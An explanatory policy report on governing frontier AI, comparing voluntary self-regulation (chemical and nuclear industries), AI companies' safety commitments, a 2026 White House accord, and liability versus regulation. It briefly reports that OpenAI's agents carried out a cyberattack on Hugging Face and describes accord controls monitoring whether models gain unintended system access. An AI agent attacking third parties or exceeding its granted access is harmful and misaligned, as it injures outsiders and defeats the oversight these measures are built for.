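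A lasting limit on the pace of AI requires somebody to decide how much progress the public should give up for safety. If developers decide this privately, they can choose the pace that suits their own profits. The plaintiffs in the *Buist* case say the companies remain free to ask Congress to decide instead. Passing a mandate would take longer than negotiating a private agreement, but the mandate would answer much of the cartel objection and let a regulator punish developers that broke the limit.

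## Do voluntary safety agreements last without an outside sanction?

Antitrust law allows AI developers to agree on many safety measures, but it does not make them keep those agreements. An industry practices self-regulation when its members set and enforce their own rules. The American chemical and nuclear industries both adopted it after disasters, with different results.

### Why companies join, and why they may not comply

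A company may join a safety agreement to build trust, since being careful puts it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals are careful too. It may also want to protect a reputation it shares with them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People did not distinguish one company from another, except near chemical plants.

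Companies may also hope to prevent legislation by showing that they can control themselves. Jennifer Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrust or consider unsafe.

These benefits go to the whole industry, including companies that do little to earn them. Suppose ten similar companies can each spend $100 million on cleaner plants, and each company's spending improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth $30 million to every one of the ten. If all ten spend the money, each gains $200 million after costs. But any one company would do better to free-ride by signing the agreement and spending nothing, because it would save $100 million and lose only $30 million. A company with half the industry's sales might spend the money whatever the others did, since its share of the benefit from its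 own spending would be $150 million. King and Lenox suggest that the chemical company Du Pont was in a similar position.

Membership can also attract companies with something to hide. After an accident, a member can cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". It works only while outsiders cannot tell which members comply.

Other researchers think self-regulation can work without formal penalties. A chief executive may be embarrassed if peers see the company lagging, managers may come to share the code's values, and companies may learn cheaper safety methods from one another.

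### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not require companies to cut pollution by any specific amount. Members set their own targets, assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time of King and Lenox's study.

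King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. In 1990, the 130 participating companies were larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than expected for their size and products.

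Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Neither method showed that the programme helped, though the second is a weak test because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions still fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier rate. One possible reason is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

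Companies choose whether to join, so a simple comparison can confuse the effect of the programme with the kind of company that joins it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the two with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead the whole company to join, but it should not directly change pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. (The method would fail if Dow developed cleaner technology for one plant and then used it at the other.)

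Membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of that decline. An earlier draft of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found an increase only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

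The same two economists found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69.3% reduction. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, put the reduction at 0.66, less than a quarter as large. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced accidents, although it had no more power to punish carelessness about accidents than about pollution.

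A likely explanation is that an explosion harms the company itself, while pollution mostly harms other people. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its staff and stops production, so a manager who learns a better safety method has a reason to use it. If this is right, companies can learn from self-regulation how to avoid harm to themselves, but it gives them little reason to prevent harm to others.

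The programme became stricter after the period these studies cover. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, in 2005 it began requiring every participant to obtain independent certification.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

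About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people, including experienced staff from other operators, to each plant for roughly two weeks. They watch the control room, examine maintenance work and interview managers, and INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public, but at an annual meeting chief executives learn how their plants compare with others. In his study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees found that this peer pressure was a powerful motive. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

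The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, can back up INPO by fining an operator or closing a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one of these cases the commission did its own inspection and then ordered a shutdown.

The record since then is good. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. But Ellis was defending his own organisation, and the figures do not isolate INPO's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every company in an industry joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no comparison group of non-members.

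### Does the regulator explain the difference?

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders". They must know enough to judge a company and be independent enough to punish it fairly. INPO had such an outsider in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but no regulator enforced Responsible Care's codes.

Events at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania support this explanation. INPO criticised the plant's management repeatedly during the 1980s, with little result. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988. Peer criticism had far more effect once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

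The two programmes differed in several other ways that could also explain the results.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked compliance | Each company assessed itself | Teams from INPO and other operators |
| Sanction from a regulator | None tied to the codes | Fines or closure of the plant |
| Number of companies | About 180 | Far fewer |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak, because states regulated electricity prices |
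| Cost of one member's accident to the others | Lost reputation | Lost reputation, a share of the damages and stricter rules |

Inspection may matter as much as punishment. Nuclear operators had to let their peers into the control room to inspect it, while chemical companies could hide poor performance from theirs. Members of a small group can also monitor each other more easily, and each has a larger stake in the group's reputation.

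Weak competition by itself seems a less convincing explanation. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets. The economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the rest in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) and found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. But INPO and the regulator were already in place by then, and a safe reactor earns more because it rarely has to stop. Her result therefore does not show that self-regulation would survive a race in which safety work causes delay.

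Two industries with so many differences cannot prove that sanctions were decisive, and the accident study suggests that they are not always necessary. Researchers also disagree about voluntary pollution programmes more generally. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies that found such programmes quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful. King has since concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

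Like the nuclear power industry, frontier AI has few companies, and they share a reputation. But AI developers compete much more intensely, no regulator licenses their models, and many of the worst harms would fall on outsiders, as pollution does.

### How well have AI companies kept their promises?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the files needed to run a copy of the model. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

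*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) broke the commitments down into specific actions and gave each of 16 companies credit for the actions it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may have protected its models but kept its security measures secret. But rivals see the same public record as the researchers did, so they have no more reason to be careful when a company keeps its promise in secret than when it breaks it.

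The commitments companies made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define intolerable levels of risk. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those levels.

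By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to the safety organisation METR. Some complied late. xAI, for example, published a draft before the Paris summit and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments. No institution had the authority to decide who was right, and Google faced no penalty.

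### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to a self-regulatory body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on safety frameworks and tests, and it helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

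This work could spread good practice, as Responsible Care seems to have done on preventing accidents. If one member discovers a way to steal model weights, the others have their own reasons to guard against it. But the forum does not inspect, grade or punish its members, so it offers a developer little protection against a rival that agrees to good practice and then skips an expensive test. Adding penalties would be difficult, partly because antitrust law limits how competitors may punish one another.

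### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some developers allow for defection in their own policies. In the April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to ensure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

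Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a dangerous model only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is careful too.

The argument for these clauses is that restraint achieves little once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. A careful developer would lose customers and influence, and the public would still be exposed to the danger. Conditional promises can also support cooperation, because in an assurance game a developer gains by telling its rivals that it will match their care.

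When companies' safety promises depend on what their rivals do, one careless company can release all the others. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping comparable safeguards. The chance that all four do so is about 66%. A clause that lets the developer relax if any rival is careless would then apply about a third of the time. A promise to delay only if every rival is careful would bind the developer at most two-thirds of the time, and less often if it could not get strong evidence about them. With nine rivals, the chance that all of them keep comparable safeguards falls to 39%.

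These clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which made no exception for a company whose rivals were careless. California's SB 53 would not prevent a developer from using such a clause, because a developer that relaxes its safeguards as its own framework allows is still following that framework.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

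1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it gains access to computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

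The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on several. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

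It is easy to verify that a company has hired an auditor, but Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline before anyone had examined a model. The auditors will also report to the company's own board, so rivals may learn that an auditor exists but not what it found. Nuclear executives, by contrast, hear how their competitors' plants performed.

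#### What happens if a company breaks the accord?

The accord imposes no legal penalty. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

A company that broke its promises could still face legal action indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the task force, could sue it for deception if it told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had. But a company that openly missed a deadline would not have deceived anyone, so the commission could not sue it on that ground.

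The government could also stop buying from a company that broke the accord. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who justified cutting off Anthropic, is another vice-chair. But the Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions, not for neglecting safety. A sanction encourages companies to be careful only if they expect to be punished for carelessness.

The threat of legislation may be the strongest pressure on the signatories. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. The threat of federal legislation is weak while the administration opposes new rules. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) says the task force has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, which gives it until about the end of January. The threat of state legislation is more credible, because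 California legislators have already introduced stricter bills and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If a federal law overrode the state rules without replacing them with comparable ones, the signatories would have less reason to comply with the accord.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has offered outsiders more access than the accord requires. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators it promised to admit in September would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could know as much about a developer as INPO's inspectors do about a nuclear plant.

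Outside evaluators would not have a regulator's power behind them. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority over it held by METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator. If Anthropic did end the arrangement, rivals and the public would notice and might suspect the worst. That risk may be enough to protect the evaluators' access in ordinary times, but it is less likely to be enough when their findings would delay an important release.

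### What a penalty for breaking a promise would add

Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira (2022) examined enforceable promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They started from the race model in which a careless developer moves faster but may lose everything, and let developers choose whether to commit to acting safely. The other party or an institution penalizes developers that break a commitment, while those that made none remain free to take risks.

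The earlier example, in which carelessness makes development 50% faster, shows why the choice matters. Suppose a commitment takes effect only if both developers sign, and that both race if they do not. If a careless developer has a 50% risk of losing everything, the payoffs are in these proportions:

| Outcome | Payoff to the developer |
|---|---|
| Both sign and keep their promise | 100 |
| Neither signs and both are careless | 75 |
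| Both sign, but this developer cheats | 150, minus any penalty |

Without a penalty, each developer would sign and then cheat, so both would end up with 75. If the penalty for cheating is more than 50, keeping the promise leaves each developer better off, and both have a reason to sign. At a risk of 20%, two careless developers would earn 120 each, so neither would sign, and both would keep the speed that benefits them. A rule that punished all careless development would slow them down too, which is the over-regulation that Han and colleagues want to avoid. In their simulations, commitments backed by penalties produced good outcomes for developers at every level of risk when the prize was close.

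Developers could create the penalty themselves, without a regulator. If antitrust law allows it, they could put down a deposit, as Tan proposes, and forfeit it if an auditor found a breach. The accord includes the promise and the auditor but not the deposit.

Developers' freedom to stay out of an agreement is harder to defend when other people bear the risk. At a 20% risk of an accident, both developers would decline to sign even if the accident would kill thousands of people who had no stake in the race.

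## Which instruments suit which harms, and how do they work together?

A safety promise is more credible when a court or regulator can punish a developer for breaking it. Whether courts or regulators give developers the better reason to be careful depends on the kind of harm.

### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation.

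The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its risks better than officials do can choose its own precautions, and liability makes it pay if it chooses badly. If officials know more, they can set a rule instead of leaving companies to learn from accidents. AI developers know the most about their own models, but a government may know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon, and it can learn about incidents across the industry by requiring every company to report them.

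Shavell also asks whether the company could pay for the harm and whether it might escape a lawsuit. It can escape one if the harm appears years later, if each victim loses too little to sue, or if nobody can prove who caused the harm. A company that couldn't pay in full or might not be sued expects to pay less than the full cost of the harm.

The last consideration is administrative cost. Suppose 1,000 businesses offer chatbots and ten of them injure someone each year. Inspecting all 1,000 at $200,000 each would cost $200 million, while ten lawsuits at $5 million each would cost $50 million. But if only five companies build frontier models, inspecting them at $5 million each costs $25 million.

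Shavell thought societies mostly choose sensibly by these standards. They leave ordinary accidents largely to the courts and regulate risks such as fire and pollution.

Competition also matters a great deal for AI, though it isn't among the four considerations. A developer may gain more from speed than it expects to pay in damages. A rule that delays every developer equally removes much of that gain.

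### Why use both?

Suppose two developers can each spend nothing, $20 million or $60 million on safety. One has a low-risk model and the other a high-risk model.

| Safety spending ($ million) | Expected harm from the low-risk model ($ million) | Expected harm from the high-risk model ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 250 |
| 20 | 20 | 150 |
| 60 | 10 | 50 |

The total of spending and harm is lowest if the low-risk developer spends $20 million on safety and the high-risk developer spends $60 million. A regulator that cannot tell them apart has to require the same of both. Courts do not need to tell them apart in advance, but if victims recover only half of their losses, the low-risk developer would rather spend nothing and expect to pay $25 million in damages than spend $20 million and still expect to pay $10 million.

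| Policy | Low-risk developer spends | High-risk developer spends | Total spending and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule requiring $20 million | 20 | 20 | 210 |
| Rule requiring $60 million | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Liability alone | 0 | 60 | 160 |
| Liability and a rule requiring $20 million | 20 | 60 | 150 |

Combining a rule with liability works best because the rule stops the low-risk developer from neglecting safety, while liability makes the high-risk developer do more than the rule requires. Shavell also concluded, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and companies sometimes escape paying for harm.

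Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave another reason for using both: companies often can't predict how much care a court will demand. In the earlier liability example, a developer that skipped a $40 million safety test expected to pay $150 million in damages if courts considered this negligent. If it sees less than a 27% chance that they would, skipping the test is cheaper. A rule requiring the test removes the doubt. (In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the proof by adding a mild assumption.)

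Kolstad and colleagues concluded that a regulator should require less when liability is also in force. Likewise, the best rule in the table requires $60 million by itself but only $20 million alongside liability.

That advice is risky when developers are racing. The high-risk developer saves only $10 million overall by spending $60 million instead of $20 million on safety. If the extra care would also lose it more than $10 million in profit to a rival, it will do only the minimum. Total spending and harm would then be $210 million, which is worse than under the strict rule alone. A regulator should therefore rely on liability to raise care above a low minimum only if expected damages outweigh the advantage of speed.

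Two institutions checking developers also catch more dangerous models than one would, provided they don't both miss the same ones. If a regulator overlooks 20% of dangerous models, courts fail to penalise 30%, and their errors are unrelated, only 6% escape both. But if both rely on the developer's own test results, they will tend to miss the same models.

### Four kinds of harm

Liability works well when a chatbot injures a user. The family usually knows which chatbot was involved and may have the messages. The developer knows more than any official about how its product responds to people in distress, and a large developer can usually pay the damages. Courts can also refuse to shift the burden of care onto users. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers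 themselves. Google can correct a recurring error once, whereas users would have to check every answer.

However, money cannot fully compensate for a death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence law alone gives poor incentives when compensation is partial and victims can affect their own exposure to the risk. A few clear rules can therefore help even here. For example, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

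A cyberattack on third parties is harder to address through the courts. If a developer's own agents carry out the attack, as OpenAI's did against Hugging Face, the developer has the records and can probably pay damages. If a criminal uses the model, victims may never find the criminal, and the developer will argue that it was not responsible. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for legal changes that would make companies legally responsible for what their systems do. Strict liability would suit agents that act on their own, but it would need to come with a duty to keep records and notify victims, because a company can't sue if it doesn't know who attacked it.

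Liability is weakest against a catastrophe, because no developer could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the case. Regulators therefore have to act beforehand, with the power to require tests and stop a model. They need tests that can tell dangerous models from safe ones and access to the models developers use internally. Liability for smaller accidents can still help prevent a catastrophe if the same carelessness causes both.

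Neither liability nor regulation is well suited to diffuse social harm, such as a general loss of trust in what people read. Suppose false material written by AI costs each of 50 million people $10. The harm totals $500 million, but nobody will sue over $10, and few could show which model wrote what they had read. Regulators can act for everyone at once, but they would struggle to measure lost trust, and in the United States free speech law limits what they can ban. Disclosure rules are easier to justify, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that companies mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. State attorneys general can also sue companies that deceive the public, without having to find a victim who lost enough to bring a case.

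| Harm | Instrument best placed | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a chatbot user | Product liability, with a few minimum safety rules | Families can prove a defect and the company can pay | Slow, expensive lawsuits that follow the injury |
| Cyberattack on third parties | Strict liability, with duties to keep records and report incidents | Investigators can trace the attack to a model | Developers may restrict useful tools and open models |
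| Catastrophe | Safety rules before release and during internal use | Regulators can recognise danger and stop a model | Delays to models that turn out to be safe |
| Diffuse social harm | Disclosure rules and lawsuits by public authorities | Someone can measure the harm and detect violations | Compliance work that may achieve little |

### How rules and lawsuits supply each other with evidence

When a disclosure rule requires a developer to publish its safety plan, people other than the regulator can use the plan. An injured person can compare it with what the developer did, and a business customer can write its promises into a contract. The developer then risks damages and lost sales as well as a small fine.

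Breaking a safety rule can also make a lawsuit easier to win. In many American states, violating a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of harm they suffered. The family of a chatbot user probably could not use California's SB 53 this way, because that law addresses catastrophic risks. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm they suffered, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

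Lawsuits can lead to better rules. Zephyr Teachout, an American law professor, gives examples in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). Lawsuits over failure to warn forced drug companies to reveal risks that regulators had missed, and product liability cases led to disclosures that encouraged rules on seat belts and labelling. AI developers that settle before trial can keep much of the evidence private, so regulators may learn less from chatbot cases than from the older ones.

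### Should following the rules be a defence?

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care but not as a complete defence, so a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more. Similarly, under the EU directive, a company can escape liability if the law required the feature that made its product defective, but not merely because the product met the minimum legal standard.

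Congress can give regulated companies stronger protection, as it did for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court held that the patient could not sue under state law over the design or labelling, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the device after a rigorous review.

A year later, the Court reached the opposite result for medicines in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's warning label, but the Court let Levine keep the damages a jury had awarded. It noted that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that manufacturers knew more than the agency about their own products, especially as new risks emerged after sale.

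The argument in *Wyeth* is a good reason not to make regulatory approval a complete defence for AI developers. Users find abilities and faults that no test revealed, and the developer usually learns of them before the regulator does. If approval ended its liability, the developer would lose a reason to look for new faults or act on them. The counterargument is that a jury sees the person who was injured but not the people a product helped, so it may demand precautions that do more harm than good.

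### Trading a liability shield for certification

Early versions of SB 813, a bill California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have rewarded developers for submitting to outside checks. The state would have authorised private bodies to certify AI models, and developers that earned a certificate would have received legal protection if someone sued over an injury or property damage.

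Whether such a trade improves safety depends on what developers would do without it. In the earlier example, liability alone leads one developer to spend nothing and the other to spend $60 million. If any developer could spend $20 million to get a certificate that protects it from all damages, both would do so. The low-risk developer would spend $20 million more and the high-risk developer would spend $40 million less, and the combined total of spending and harm would rise from $160 million to $210 million.

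If the certificate required $60 million, the high-risk developer would take the same care as before but no longer compensate its victims. The low-risk developer would find the certificate too expensive and still spend nothing. The trade lowers total costs only if the certifier can require $20 million from the low-risk developer and $60 million from the high-risk one, which takes knowledge that regulators often lack.

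A shield looks more useful when competition is fierce. Without one, the high-risk developer chooses the higher level of care only if the delay costs it less than $10 million in profit lost to rivals. A certificate that required $60 million of spending would save it another $25 million in expected damages, so it would accept a delay costing up to $35 million. The shield rewards care, but it does so by denying victims compensation.

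Lawmakers can give certified developers less protection from liability, so that those developers still have some reason to go beyond the certificate's requirements when they learn of a new danger. A certificate could create only a presumption of reasonable care, which a victim could overcome by showing that the developer ignored a known danger. Lawmakers could also protect certified developers from punitive damages but not from having to compensate victims, or withdraw protection from any developer that hid test results.

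The public also loses less from a liability shield where liability had little effect. If a developer could pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, replacing its liability with a strict safety rule sacrifices little deterrence. The public loses much more when a shield covers injuries to chatbot users, because lawsuits work comparatively well there. A single shield for every kind of harm would therefore be a bad policy, even if it required a demanding certificate.

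### The dispute of September 2026

Three days after Amodei called for developers to slow down, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give them "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators responsible for what they built (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated this on CNBC the following week, saying that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that developers "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

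#### What had developers requested?

Amodei requested a narrow waiver of antitrust law, which does not match Bessent's description. The defence bill exemption that Gold reported also concerned antitrust law. Such a waiver would not stop a family from suing over a death, or Hugging Face from suing over an attack.

Bessent had firmer grounds for suspicion in another case, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI, as Bracken noted. Teachout lists several other industry requests, including a federal licensing agency and a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and sees them all as attempts to escape ordinary law, including liability. Her list contains no direct request for immunity from injury lawsuits, but because most American liability law is state law, a broadly worded federal law that overrode state law could have that effect.

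#### The case for relying on liability

Liability already exists, does not require officials to predict what a new technology will do, and applies even to companies that no regulator thought to cover. Ramakrishnan observes that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, largely governs frontier AI while there is so little regulation of how companies develop and release models. LawAI calls liability the most suitable tool for many of AI's harms, in reply to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who argues that judges lack the technical expertise to apply it consistently.

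Regulatory capture is another argument for liability. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue instead. A company may escape the rules altogether by winning over one agency, but it cannot win over every victim, judge and state attorney general. Teachout makes a similar case for spreading enforcement widely, though she also wants new safety laws.

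Teachout also argues that investors will not fund products that carry enormous liability. The evidence so far is against this, since OpenAI raised billions of dollars after the attack on Hugging Face.

#### The case for regulation as well

In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. He points out that commercial aviation has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, adds that cars, drugs and financial services are also subject to government standards, verification, incident investigation and liability.

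At the 2023 hearing, Marcus replied to Hawley that litigation could take a decade or more. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. A threat of that size might well deter IBM, but it would do less to deter a start-up that could never pay or a developer that expected to win the race before the case reached trial. Marcus also said that existing law dealt with individual pieces of misinformation but not misinformation produced wholesale, which is the problem of diffuse harm. According to Marcus, Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.

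A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't. Bessent's remark that developers can slow down whenever they want doesn't account for this collective action problem.

Even if the country relies on liability, Congress or the states may still have to write new laws. The investor Mark Cuban asked Sacks who could be trusted to adapt the law to AI. Strict liability for agents, compulsory insurance and larger punitive damages would make liability a serious deterrent to the worst harms, but all three would require changes to the law. Without them, the argument for liability alone is convincing for injuries to users but weak for catastrophes.

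Lawmakers can regulate AI developers without exempting them from liability. In October 2026, a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people themselves. States can use both liability and regulation because they write most liability law and their own safety rules.
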